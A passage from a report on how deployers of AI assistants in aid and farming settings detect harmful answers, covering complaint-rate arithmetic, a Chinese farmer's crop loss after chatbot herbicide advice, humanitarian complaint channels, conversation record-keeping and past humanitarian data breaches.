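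### From 3,000 harmful answers to 54 complaints

The following example combines these obstacles, using only invented numbers. An assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 3% are harmful. Each chance in the table applies only to the cases that remain after the step above it.

| Step | Chance | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a harmful answer | 3% of 100,000 | 3,000 |
| The user notices that something is wrong | 0.3 | 900 |
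| She blames the assistant, not the weather or herself | 0.5 | 450 |
| She knows of a complaint channel | 0.3 | 135 |
| She dares to use it | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| Someone records what she says | 0.8 | 54 |

The reporting rate is 54 out of 3,000, or 1.8%. No single step looks hopeless. For example, half of the users who know about the hotline would dare to call it. Surveys of aid recipients offer some evidence on who knows about complaint channels and who trusts them, but the estimates of how likely users are to notice an error and blame the assistant for it are close to guesswork.

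Suppose the deployer then perfects its complaints channel, so that everyone knows about it, nobody is afraid to use it and staff record every call. Complaints rise from 54 to 450, but 2,550 harmful answers still go unreported because the user never noticed the harm or blamed it on something else.

The complaints would also make subtle errors look rarer than they are. Suppose that half of the 3,000 harmful answers contain fairly obvious errors, which 55% of users notice, and half contain subtle ones, which only 5% notice. On average 30% of users still notice, and there are still 54 complaints, but about 50 of them concern obvious errors and only four or five concern subtle ones.

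A low reporting rate does less damage when the same error keeps recurring. If a wrong dose in one document reaches 200 farmers, and each has a 1.8% chance of producing a recorded complaint, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − 0.982²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

So the deployer would almost certainly hear about it. But a wrong dose is a subtle error, and in the example users report only 0.3% of subtle errors, so the chance of at least one complaint is about 45%. Both figures assume that farmers complain independently of one another. If all 200 farmers speak a language that nobody at the hotline understands, the chance is close to zero. And when a single complaint does arrive, someone has to recognise that there may be 200 bad answers and look for the document.

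### Why few complaints can mean many errors

If every complaint is justified, the number that a deployer receives is

complaints = answers × error rate × reporting rate

If users report 10% of its errors, an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time produces 200 complaints per 100,000 answers. An assistant that is wrong 20% of the time produces the same number if users report only 1% of its errors. A deployer that sees only the complaints cannot tell which assistant it has.

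Complaint counts are especially risky for comparing groups of users. Suppose an assistant answers 5% of questions wrongly in Hindi and 15% wrongly in Gikuyu, and that Hindi speakers report 4% of errors while Gikuyu speakers report 1%. For every 100,000 answers in each language, the deployer gets 200 complaints in Hindi and 150 in Gikuyu. The Gikuyu service looks better, though it makes three times as many errors. This pattern is plausible because speakers of poorly supported languages tend to get worse answers and are also less likely to find a hotline that works in their language.

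Changes in the number of complaints over time are just as hard to interpret. If a deployer advertises its hotline on the radio and complaints double, the assistant may be as good as before. A funder that treats complaints as a sign of failure would then penalise the deployer for inviting them. Complaints can also fall because discouraged users have stopped complaining or stopped using the assistant.

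The deployer needs another way to measure the error rate, such as having experts grade a random sample of answers. If they found 30 harmful answers in 1,000, the deployer in the example could estimate that its 54 complaints corresponded to about 3,000 harmful answers. Without such a check, the deployer can use complaints to find particular errors but can learn very little from them about how many there are.

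### A loss he could see and trace

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in China's Anhui province, suffered a loss that was unusually easy to notice and explain. On 10 July 2026 he asked an AI assistant how to deal with weeds and insects on his sesame. It recommended spraying the field by drone with two herbicides and two insecticides, and he did. The next day the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). He lost 150 mu (about 10 hectares) of sesame. The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* puts the damage at about 31.5 million won, roughly $20,000.

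When Wu asked the assistant what had gone wrong, it answered that one of the herbicides, fomesafen, had killed the sesame. Local pesticide dealers told a reporter that fomesafen is meant for soybean fields and that nobody should spray it on sesame. The conversation was still on Wu's phone, so the reporter could read the plan he had followed.

Wu faced almost none of the usual obstacles to complaining. The damage to his sesame appeared overnight, too soon for drought or disease to be another explanation. *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 百姓关注, identifies the general commercial chatbot he used as Doubao, and there is no sign that he depended on its maker for anything else. The press also took up his case. Even so, customer service said only that the software had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the web, and that staff would find out which source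 was responsible and log his complaint. The reporter had heard nothing more when the story was published.

Wu was sceptical of the assistant at first, but its answers seemed sound for more than a year, and he came to do whatever it recommended. He had never noticed the small print above the conversation warning that AI could be wrong and that users should check. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* attributes the loss to his failure to verify the answer. If the press holds the farmer responsible even in a case this clear, users with less clear cases understandably blame themselves.

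The details also became less accurate as the story spread. TechRadar turned fomesafen into "flusulfasulfaether", so an engineer using that article to trace the bad advice would have searched for a chemical that does not exist. *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, gives the area in acres instead of mu, which makes the field six times too large. A complaint that passes through a translator, a hotline worker and a vendor could lose its meaning in the same way.

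Wu's case became news because it was dramatic, so we can't infer from it how often assistants give such advice. If the plan had cut his yield by only a tenth, he might have blamed the weather and kept using the assistant.

### Better ways to ask

The simplest and most effective remedy in the Bangalore experiment was for the interviewer to stop saying that one of the players was hers. Drivers then had little trouble recognising the bad clip. A deployer could apply this by hiring outside interviewers to play users two recorded answers without revealing which came from the assistant. But Dell and colleagues warn that researchers can rarely hide every link between themselves and the product. A farmer who gets a call about an advice line, for example, will probably assume that the caller is connected to it.

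Interviewers who share the users' background also help. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones tested this in *Culture and International Usability Testing* with 16 Indian graduate students at an American university. They took the website of a charity for Indian development and added faults such as inconsistent links and a black background, which is inauspicious in Indian culture. After using the site, eight students discussed it with an Indian interviewer and eight with a white American one.

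When the interviewer was Indian, the students identified more problems, made more suggestions and more negative comments, and gave the site a lower rating. With the American interviewer, they were more complimentary and said less about anything specifically Indian. Two students mentioned the drawing of Gandhi in the charity's logo, both to the Indian interviewer.

This study was very small and had only one interviewer on each side, so the interviewers' personalities may explain part of the difference. The Indian interviewer also chatted with students about their home states and about Indian events in town, so friendliness may have mattered as much as a shared culture. In Bangalore, a local interviewer reduced the bias but did not remove it. When she said the bad clip was hers, 18 of 50 drivers still preferred it, compared with four when nobody claimed it.

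A local interviewer can have drawbacks too. The borrowers in Ramesh and colleagues' study liked loan apps partly because neighbours would not find out about their debts. A woman who got bad advice about contraception might rather tell a stranger on the phone than someone from her own village. The researchers propose online spaces where users could share bad experiences anonymously and press for changes together. They did not test the idea, and it would not reach people with only a basic phone.

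Interviewers can also ask about events instead of opinions. The suggestion comes from a 1999 study of government health centres in Indonesia, where patients were reluctant to criticise their care. Dell and colleagues also recommend it, but their experiment did not test it. For example, an interviewer would ask a farmer what she sprayed, how much she mixed into each litre of water, and what happened to the crop, rather than whether the advice was good.

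If it works, this approach has a large advantage over a complaint channel, because the farmer does not have to notice an error, decide whose fault it was or find the courage to criticise anyone. An agronomist can compare what she did with what the assistant told her and with what she should have done. But she may misremember what she did, and a crop may have failed for another reason. The interviewer has to call back after the spray has had time to work, and the deployer must have kept a record of the assistant's original answer.

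## How well do aid agencies' complaint channels work?

Aid agencies ran hotlines, help desks and suggestion boxes long before they had AI assistants, and their experience is the best available guide to how many people know where to complain and how many dare to. Aid workers call the principle behind these channels "accountability to affected people", meaning that an agency should answer for its conduct to the people it serves as well as to its donors.

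### What the standard requires

The sector's main rules are in CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere's *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2024), the second edition of a standard launched in 2014. The fifth of its nine commitments to people in crisis is that they "can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed".

To meet that commitment, an organisation must offer safe and accessible ways to complain that suit every group in a community. It must check regularly that people know how to complain, what will happen when they do, and how staff should behave. It must investigate and resolve each complaint or pass it to someone who can, with special care for victims of abuse. Other commitments require it to communicate in languages people understand, use complaints to improve its work, and tell people what it has changed.

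The 2014 edition promised only access to "safe and responsive mechanisms to handle complaints", according to *Comparison table CHS 2014 2024* (2024). An agency could more easily claim to have kept that promise by opening a hotline than it can under the new wording, which makes it harder to ignore what happens after someone calls.

The standard defines support as any work or activity an organisation provides, which includes an advice line that uses an AI assistant, even though the standard does not mention AI. By the end of 2025, 491 organisations had endorsed it and 12 donors required or formally requested its use, according to CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Adoption is still voluntary, so a government ministry that offers farmers an assistant could adopt the standard, but the standard does not require it to.

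### One complaint, six steps

A woman in a refugee camp might ask an aid agency's AI assistant when the next food distribution is, get the wrong date, and walk two hours to a closed warehouse.

A user's complaint first has to reach someone who will write it down (intake). She may well mention it to a nurse or a guard, or type it into the assistant. In The Engine Room and IFRC's *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a study for the Red Cross, practitioners reported that people often complained through whatever channel they were already using rather than the one designed for complaints. If the agency's database records only complaints made to the hotline, the agency may never count hers.

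Whoever takes a complaint also has to understand the complainant's language. If she speaks Dinka and the database is in English, the only record may be a hotline worker's one-line summary of what an interpreter said.

Staff then sort complaints, so that a report of abuse doesn't wait behind a question about blankets. DanChurchAid (DCA), a Danish aid agency, received 4,312 operational complaints through its country offices in 2024, and most were requests for support or minor complaints, according to DCA's *Annual Complaint Report 2024* (2025). Among so many routine cases, a complaint about a wrong date looks like a request for information. A worker gives the woman the right date and closes the case to her satisfaction, but the assistant keeps giving everyone else the wrong date.

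If the worker does recognise an error, the next step is to refer it to a team that can correct it. Agencies are often bad at handling complaints that nobody in particular is responsible for. After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, each agency asked people about its own projects and seldom recorded anything else. *Nonhuman humanitarianism* (Madianou, 2021) recounts from earlier fieldwork that the wider concerns they did record went unanswered because they fell outside each agency's remit. An assistant's mistake could easily go unanswered in the same way, since the food team did not write the answer and the software team does not handle complaints.

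The last two steps are replying to the woman and changing the programme, and an agency can do one without the other. It may apologise to her but leave the wrong date in the system, or it may correct the date without telling her, so she has no reason to think that complaining works.

### Scores on the complaints commitment

Organisations can check themselves against the standard, pay for independent verification, or seek certification, which involves yearly audits. The current scale goes up to 4. A score between 1 and 2 means an organisation is making efforts, but not systematically. A score between 2 and 3 means its efforts are systematic but leave important gaps, and a score above 3 means it complies fully.

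The average scores on complaints come from the 2018, 2020 and 2022 editions of CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report*.

| Period of the checks | Number | Average score on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 to July 2018 | 43 evaluations | 2.1 |
| 2018 and 2019 | 56 organisations | 1.91 |
| 2015 to 2021 | 95 organisations | 1.94 |

Complaints scored lowest of the nine commitments every time. All three scores are based on the 2014 wording. The periods overlap, so the table does not show a clean trend. The score of 2.1 also conflicts with CHS Alliance's later statement that the average had never reached 2, possibly because the 2018 chart used a scale of 0 to 5.

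In the 2018 data, agencies generally scored higher for having a policy than for what their staff did. CHS Alliance reported that one of the weakest points was whether agencies consulted communities about the design of complaint channels. Agencies coordinate with one another much better than they handle complaints. The 56 agencies checked in 2018 and 2019 averaged 2.89 on coordination.

Repeated outside checks seem to help. Twelve organisations that went through a full four-year certification cycle raised their complaints score from 1.94 to 2.22, their largest gain on any commitment. *Improvement of audit scores*, by the Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI), which carries out the audits, describes 12 organisations that started at 1.6 and improved by 22% in three years. That would take them to about 1.95, still too low to count as systematic. Organisations that keep paying for audits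 are probably keener than most to improve, and some of the gain may come from learning what auditors look for.

Organisations that assessed themselves scored 39% higher on complaints, on average, than those having a first independent verification and 25% higher than those having a first certification audit, according to the *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study* (2024). No other commitment showed such a large gap. The self-assessment scores came from staff opinions and a document review, whereas auditors also interviewed people in the communities. These were different organisations, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in complaint handling. But a deployer that asks its own staff whether users can complain will probably get too favourable an answer.

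A shortage of money is now making the problem worse. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 200 verified organisations, found that community engagement and safeguarding were among the first things that agencies short of funds cut. The largest humanitarian organisations had still not been verified. In ICVA and InterAction's *OCHA US Reserve Allocation Member Survey* (2026), several aid organisations complained that six-month grants left little room for involving communities. The shortage also makes AI assistants attractive, so an agency may introduce one just as it lays off the staff who would have heard complaints about it.

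### Who knows how to complain, and who gets a reply?

The nonprofit Ground Truth Solutions interviews aid recipients directly to find out what they think. In 2021, it worked with CHS Alliance to survey 2,845 people in Chad. Only 49% knew how to submit a complaint, although 78% of the aid workers surveyed thought that people knew. CHS Alliance reports that 36% of those who had complained said they never got a response.

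In the last section's invented example, 30% of users who had noticed a harmful answer and blamed the assistant knew of a complaint channel. Using Chad's 49% instead raises the number of recorded complaints from 54 to 88, out of 3,000 harmful answers. Even 88 may be too high, because someone who knows where to report a missing sack of grain may not realise that the same desk takes complaints about a chatbot.

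People may also know about a channel without trusting it. A female refugee in southern Chad told the researchers, "I cannot submit a complaint without having problems." A community leader near Lake Chad said that people avoided complaint channels because using them changed nothing and they might lose their aid. Survey answers about trust are also vulnerable to response bias. For Ground Truth Solutions' *To increase trust, first improve communication* (2021), interviewers asked whether people in the respondent's community felt able to report abuse by aid providers, a wording that lets respondents describe fear without admitting that they feel it.

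Surveys elsewhere suggest that many people lack the information they would need to complain. In April 2025 allAfrica described a Ground Truth Solutions survey of more than 400 people in South Darfur, Sudan, in which 70% did not know how agencies decided on aid distribution. A displaced woman there said people with no aid didn't know whom to complain to. In earthquake-hit parts of Haiti in 2022, only 17% of people surveyed felt informed about the aid available. People can't easily report being wrongly left out if they don't know who was supposed to be included. Similarly, an assistant's users can't easily object to an answer about eligibility if nobody has told them the rules.

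Some people do not try to complain. Ground Truth Solutions' *Listening is not enough* quotes a woman in Les Cayes, Haiti, who said that the only right people had was to receive, because they knew nothing about what those in charge were doing. In 2021, fewer than half of people surveyed in Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Chad, Somalia and Uganda said that aid organisations considered their opinion.

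Chad may have improved since then. The notes to a more recent episode of the podcast Trumanitarian, featuring Sophie Tolstrup of Ground Truth Solutions, describe the country as a positive outlier where communities feel respected and able to give feedback. The notes include no figure comparable to the 49%, but they are a reason not to treat silence as a fixed feature of a place or culture.

### Who is missing from the complaints?

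Complaint totals depend heavily on where an agency has staff. DCA received 4,312 complaints in 2024, a third fewer than the year before, and attributes the fall mainly to cuts in its staff and operations in Syria. Because Syrians had fewer staff to complain to, the fall isn't evidence that they had fewer problems.

Phone channels can leave out most of a settlement. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, tested a chatbot in two neighbouring refugee camps in Kenya. In Kakuma 90% of households had some kind of phone, but in Kalobeyei fewer than 20% did, and charging one was difficult and expensive. Many young refugees said they had Facebook accounts but could not get into them because they lacked the identity papers needed for a Kenyan SIM card.

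Language further limits who can use the bot. WFP offered it in English, saying that most of its intended users spoke the language. Madianou objects that this shut out older people, who also had more trouble getting online, and argues for versions in Dinka, Kiswahili and Somali. Women may not be able to use a household phone freely. The Engine Room and IFRC point out that many people share phones or SIM cards, and that abusive relatives may read a woman's messages. People with limited literacy, older people and some disabled people also have trouble with text-based bots.

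There is little published evidence on which channels people would prefer. In the Red Cross study, practitioners said that people wanted to reach someone who could deal with a complicated problem, and that there was still demand for face-to-face services after the pandemic. Privacy also matters. In the Philippines, people who felt a debt of gratitude would not criticise agencies in public, even when they were scathing in private, so an open village meeting would have missed their complaints. Some agencies ask people how they want to give feedback. The UN refugee agency's 2025 household survey in Sudan, UNHCR's *Multi Sectoral Needs Assessment* (2026), included a question about how each household would like to comment on aid and on aid workers' conduct. A deployer could ask users the same about its assistant before choosing a channel.

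### Can a chatbot take complaints?

Agencies began using chatbots to collect feedback around 2016, well before most of them had language models. The Red Cross study looked at what the agencies had learned by early 2023, drawing on interviews with 11 practitioners and five survey replies. Most of the bots matched keywords or followed a script.

The practitioners found the feedback useful but unrepresentative. People often left satisfaction surveys unanswered, and those most in need were often not online. Sometimes people wrote about needs that the agency had not planned for. One organisation built a bot to counter false rumours about Covid-19 and heard mostly from people looking for food aid, which it could not provide. Users of another bot reported dangerous situations to it, although it was not designed for that.

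The bots did not always save work, either. Staff described "double work", such as reading conversations to see whether people had got what they needed and collecting details that the bot had missed. One organisation went back to forms and surveys, while another saved some time after extensive testing. One communications expert estimated that only about a third of people using an organisation's bot clearly understood that it was a bot. Users who think they have already told staff about a problem have little reason to report it again.

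Madianou, a media scholar, makes the more basic objection that aid agencies' bots reduce communication to short commands and templates, because the agency has decided in advance what counts as feedback. She interviewed 45 people between 2016 and 2020, including aid workers, donors and software developers, and tried WFP's Kenyan bot ten times. When she asked it why people in the two camps received different amounts of money, it replied that it did not understand and sent her back to the menu.

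Madianou thinks this suits the agency. After Typhoon Haiyan, agencies set up text-message hotlines for survivors, but used the messages mainly to show donors that they were listening. Many survivors felt cut off from the agencies, especially when nobody replied. She warns that bots could similarly offer only an "illusion of accountability", while the agency gains cheap data and its commercial partner gains publicity.

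The case for bots is that they can fill gaps left by hotlines, which close at night unless someone pays for a night shift and can serve Lingala speakers only while a Lingala speaker is on duty. The language charity CLEAR Global built a Covid-19 bot that worked in French, Congolese Swahili and Lingala, and a UN telecommunications group built a bot for Libya because its call centre had too many calls. People may also find it easier to type an embarrassing question to a bot than to ask it in person, provided nobody else reads their phone. Remote channels can also keep working when offices close. Three-quarters of 76 aid workers surveyed in 2020 said the pandemic had affected complaint channels at least moderately, and CHS Alliance reports that organisations with remote options already in place tended to cope better.

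Neither study settles the argument, because neither includes interviews with people who used the bots. Madianou's evidence about aid recipients comes from her earlier work in the Philippines and concerns text messages. Part of her criticism is also out of date. A current language model would have understood her question about the two camps, and people can complain to it in long, rambling messages. But it might have invented a plausible reason for the difference in payments, which would be harder to recognise as a failure than "I don't understand".

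But her point about what agencies do with feedback applies equally to a better bot. A bot can improve intake and sometimes translation, but someone at the agency still has to investigate the complaint, reply and change something. An agency that didn't reply to 36% of the people who complained to a person could use a bot to collect many more complaints and leave those unanswered too.

### What should a complaint about an assistant record?

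On 2 December 2020, WFP's bot told Madianou that the next monthly payment would arrive on 27 May. She kept the transcript, which shows the mistake. If a refugee had reported it to a hotline, the record might have read "caller says payment date was wrong". Someone checking the bot a week later, after a colleague had updated it, would have found a correct date and closed the complaint as unfounded.

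Complaint forms designed for food and cash aid have no obvious place for the minimum details an engineer needs in a record of an AI assistant's wrong answer.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The question, in the user's own words or voice, with any transcript and translation | Finding out whether the software misheard or mistranslated it |
| The full answer, as text and as audio if the assistant spoke | Comparing it with the right answer, and catching a number that the synthetic voice misread |
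| The language and, if known, the dialect | Noticing that one group gets more bad answers than others |
| The date and time | Recognising information that was out of date |
| The version of the base model, the deployer's instructions and the document collection, with the passages retrieved | Tracing the cause, and finding other users who got the same answer |
| What the user did next and what happened | Judging how serious the error was |

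Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor substitute for this record. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have replaced the model since, so a correct second answer doesn't prove that the first was correct.

Users can't supply most of these details, and shouldn't have to. A farmer on a basic phone has no transcript and doesn't know which base model the assistant uses. The deployer can automatically record the technical details of every conversation and give each one a number, so that a hotline worker only has to find the right conversation. But if the deployer deletes everything after 30 days, a farmer whose spray fails after six weeks will complain when there is no longer a record to check.

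Keeping full conversations puts users' privacy at risk, because people tell assistants about illnesses, violence and immigration problems. In the Red Cross study, staff at two organisations said they had switched to bots with only menus and buttons because users kept typing in more personal information than the bots needed. A deployer can reduce the risk by putting only the conversation number in the complaints database and letting very few people open the conversation itself. Matching a complaint to a conversation is easy if the farmer calls the hotline from the phone she used for the assistant. If she borrowed a neighbour's, the hotline worker will have to ask roughly when she used the assistant and what she asked about.

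## How were past harms from humanitarian data discovered?

Stored conversations let a deployer trace a bad answer, but they could also hurt users if they reached an abusive husband or the government a refugee had fled. Aid agencies have already faced such dangers with registration data. Three well-documented cases, in Bangladesh, in Yemen and on the Red Cross's servers, show who discovered the problem and how long it took. Oxfam, a British charity, held back before any harm had occurred.

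### The Rohingya lists

By 2021 more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled Myanmar for Bangladesh. In June 2018 the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and Bangladesh's government began jointly registering them. Staff asked about each family and its place of origin, and collected biometric data such as fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees then received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

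Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021 so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). From 2019 the lists included data from the joint registration. Myanmar approved about 42,000 people for return.

Of the 24 refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 believed that the registration was only for a headcount and the card. One of them looked at his receipt back at his tent and saw that the box allowing Myanmar to have his data was ticked, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Another 21 refugees learned that they were on the list only after Myanmar had approved them, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone to return by the time Human Rights Watch published its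 findings.

UNHCR gives a very different account in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). It maintains that staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, explained the choice in the refugees' own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It also says that families who refused got the same aid as everyone else.

The interviews can't show how many of the 830,000 understood what they were agreeing to. Myanmar had approved 21 of the 24 interviewees, compared with about 5% of everyone on the lists, so they were not typical. But UNHCR's public messages make the refugees' account more believable. In September 2018 one of its officers told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the card was not associated with repatriation, but also said that Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar. UNHCR later conceded to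 Human Rights Watch that fuller explanations might have helped in some cases.

In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, the researcher Zara Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that the data could be used to push people back against their will. Refugees protested in the camps in November 2018, partly because they feared the same thing. UNHCR told Reuters in response that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", though UNHCR says the quotation lacked context. It had carried out several smaller risk assessments, but not the full data protection assessment that its own policy required.

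Human Rights Watch published its findings three years after the registration began. By then Myanmar already had the data, including fingerprints, which people cannot change. UNHCR denied breaking its policies and said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees.

### Stolen food and a fight over fingerprints in Yemen

The problems in Yemen began with false records, which WFP, the UN's food agency, uncovered in a review. It started the review in 2018 after hearing a growing number of reports that traders were selling its food in the markets of the capital, Sana'a, which the Houthi armed movement controls. That December, WFP announced that a survey of people registered for food aid had found that many in the capital were not getting their rations. Its monitors photographed trucks illicitly removing food from distribution centres. They also found falsified distribution records and local officials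 manipulating the choice of recipients. At least one of WFP's local partners, which had ties to the Houthi-run education ministry, had committed fraud.

WFP's announcement doesn't include when the thefts began or what people knew about the records in their names. WFP proposed to fix the problem by collecting more data, using biometrics to check that each ration reached the right person. According to Welsh (2019), in *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*, the Houthis objected that Yemeni law did not allow a UN agency to control such data. In June 2019, after talks that had dragged on since December 2017, WFP suspended food aid for 850,000 people in the city but continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers (WFP, *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*).

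WFP had good reason to distrust the Houthis, who were diverting food to their fighters or selling it, according to an International Crisis Group analyst Welsh interviewed. But whatever their motives, the Houthis' objection raised a serious question, because WFP was trying to feed 12 million people, nearly half the population, and a database of their fingerprints would be valuable to either side in the war.

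Aid resumed that August under an agreement with worrying terms. An internal audit by WFP (2020) found that the biometric data would be kept in a server room shared with the Houthi authorities, who would in practice carry out some key controls. The registration never got going, and five years later another audit by WFP (2025) reported that the authorities still did not allow biometrics and that a trial in three districts had recorded only details such as names. Outdated recipient lists and a lack of money contributed to WFP's decision in December 2023 to suspend general food aid for 9.5 million people in Houthi areas.

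Data stored in a UN office can also be seized. In August 2025 Houthi forces raided the offices of WFP and two other UN agencies, detained at least 11 staff and took data storage devices, according to DW's *Why are Yemen's Houthi group targeting aid workers?* (2025). In a later raid they took phones, servers and computers, a UN official said in The Media Line's *Houthis Detain Dozens of UN Staff in Sana’a*. Neither report identifies whose data the devices held.

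### A theft the victims could not see

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding information on more than 515,000 people. They included people separated from their families by war or disaster, missing people and detainees. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the records, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). A detainee's mother, for example, may have given her details to a local volunteer without thinking about where they would be stored.

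The hackers had designed most of their files to get past the ICRC's anti-malware software. A security company hired by the ICRC noticed something odd within 70 days of the break-in, after more advanced monitoring tools were installed. On 18 January the ICRC established that the hackers had had access to the data, and it told the public the next day. It also had to shut down the systems it used to reunite families, so the people whose data was at risk lost some of the help they had shared that data to get.

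None of those 515,000 people could have raised the alarm, because copying a file leaves the original where it was. They would have noticed only if someone had used the information against them, and even then they might not have guessed how that person got it.

Thefts of humanitarian data continue. In December 2026 UNHCR disclosed that hackers had broken into its health information system and exposed the data of 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, including sensitive health information about 140,000 of them (Greig, 2026, *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*). UNHCR has not disclosed when the attack took place, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. Six months before the disclosure, someone had gained access to the app that people in Gaza used to register for WFP aid (Llopart, 2026, *Una brecha de seguridad en la ONU expone los datos*). Rights groups condemned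 the attack and urged WFP to protect the people affected (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026, *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*).

### Oxfam waited

In 2015, Oxfam placed a moratorium on its use of biometrics so that it could study the risks. Early in the Rohingya emergency, Oxfam's *Questioning the use of biometric technology in humanitarian response* mentioned the concern that refugees' data could reach their persecutors.

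The pause was hard to keep up because donors and partner organisations were already using biometrics, and the technology promised to reduce fraud. Biometric Update's *More education needed for biometrics ethics in humanitarian context* quotes James Eaton-Lee, Oxfam's head of information security, as saying it was difficult to maintain a moratorium "when you don't know what safe looks like". In May 2021 Oxfam adopted a policy that allows biometrics under seven principles and sets "red lines" that projects must not cross, according to Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs*. Staff must plan the safeguards when they apply for funding, or leave biometrics out.

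Nobody can show that Oxfam's pause on biometrics prevented a particular harm, or how much fraud it allowed. It did not protect the Rohingya, because other organisations were collecting their data. But Oxfam had no fingerprints to retrieve, and it worked out its rules before it had a database to justify.

### Did the people harmed find out first?

| Case | First sign of trouble | Who established the facts | Time taken | What changed |
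|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya data | Refugees' protests, after an outside researcher's warning | Human Rights Watch | Three years from the start of registration | UNHCR conceded that some explanations could have been better, but Myanmar already had the data |
| Food aid in Yemen | Reports of food on sale in markets | WFP's monitors and its survey of recipients | Unknown, because WFP did not date the first thefts | A two-month suspension, then an agreement on biometrics that the authorities never carried out |
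| Red Cross records | An anomaly on the servers | A hired security company and the ICRC | Up to 70 days | The ICRC shut down the affected systems |

Outsiders and internal checks established the facts in all three cases, but they were not always the first to suspect harm. The victims of the Red Cross data theft could not see it. In Bangladesh, refugees had correctly suspected harm by 2018, but UNHCR reassured them instead of checking. A better complaint channel would only have given UNHCR the same warning again.

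People in Yemen must have known that their food had not arrived. In its announcement, WFP credited the market reports and its own review and did not mention complaints, although it had run a free hotline since 2016. In October 2019, 300 high-priority hotline cases from 2017 and 2018 were still open. The audit did not publish their subjects, so some of those callers may have reported the theft before WFP found it. By the end of 2024, the backlog had grown to 52,650 open cases, including 15,000 high-priority ones more than 90 days old. Asking recipients directly whether their rations had come did work.

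These are also the cases that somebody investigated and published. A harm is unlikely to appear in an audit or a Human Rights Watch report if only the victims noticed it and nobody listened to them. The three cases are therefore good evidence that noticing harm to oneself is often not enough, though they are poor evidence that people seldom notice it.

### Consent when the card is at stake

Agencies often justify collecting data by pointing out that people agreed to it. One of the 24 Rohingya whom Human Rights Watch interviewed did remember a UNHCR officer asking whether Myanmar could have his data. He said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

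Even if UNHCR is right that he would have received the card anyway, his consent was not free, because he didn't know that. To consent freely, a person who depends on an agency has to understand the request, be able to refuse without losing help, and believe that refusing is safe. An agency's rules can guarantee equal treatment without convincing someone whose family needs to eat. UNHCR's handbook on repatriation warns staff against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because refugees may think they need one to get the other.

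In Biometric Update's *You cannot trust a vendor*, Elizabeth Shaughnessy, a data privacy analyst at Oxfam, said that people cannot give informed consent without a genuine choice. According to the ICRC's data protection handbook (third edition, 2024), aid organisations often cannot rely on consent for this reason. They need another justification, such as protecting someone's life, and must be able to defend it themselves.

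The same problem arises when an assistant opens a call with a recorded notice that staff may review conversations. If the only way to refuse is to hang up, a woman with a feverish child will stay on the line. The deployer could let her refuse to have the conversation stored and still get an answer. That would be fairer, but the people with the most reason to want privacy would be the most likely to refuse, so reviewers would see fewer answers on subjects such as HIV and abortion, where errors can be most dangerous.

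### What a conversation gives away

People may tell an assistant anything, not only what fits in the boxes of a registration form. A patient might reveal that she has HIV and that her husband doesn't know. A refugee might describe the route his brother plans to take across a border. A stored phone number could connect either conversation to a person, and so might a voice recording alone.

Reviewers often need the same details that could do harm. A nurse cannot judge whether the assistant gave the right advice about missed HIV tablets if someone has deleted all mention of HIV. In the asylum example, the reviewer can see that advice to contact the embassy is harmful only if they know that the user fled that embassy's government.

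One option is to leave the record with the user. *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross’s Biometric Policy* (Hayes and Marelli, 2023) discusses the ICRC's policy, which favours putting fingerprints on a card that the aid recipient keeps, so that there is no central database to steal. Similarly, a WhatsApp user has a copy of her conversation and could show it to staff if she had a complaint. But a caller on a basic phone has no copy, and staff would never see errors that users did not notice. Keeping a copy on a shared phone can also put the user in danger.

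### What each safeguard costs

Removing names protects people less than it seems to. If the only midwife in a small village asks about her own HIV test, her neighbours would recognise her without a name. Software that finds names is also likely to miss more of them in languages it handles poorly. Removing too much, however, can hide information that reviewers need. A filter that deletes long numbers to hide phone numbers could also delete a date, and without place names a reviewer couldn't tell whether planting advice suited the district. Voice recordings are hard to make anonymous, but reviewers need them to check whether the software misheard the question.

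Full anonymity would also leave the deployer unable to warn users if, for example, reviewers found that an assistant had given 200 farmers the wrong dose. Instead, the deployer could replace each phone number in the conversations with a code and store the list linking codes to numbers elsewhere, under separate control. Staff could then still call the farmers, but a thief would have to steal both files to connect phone numbers to conversations.

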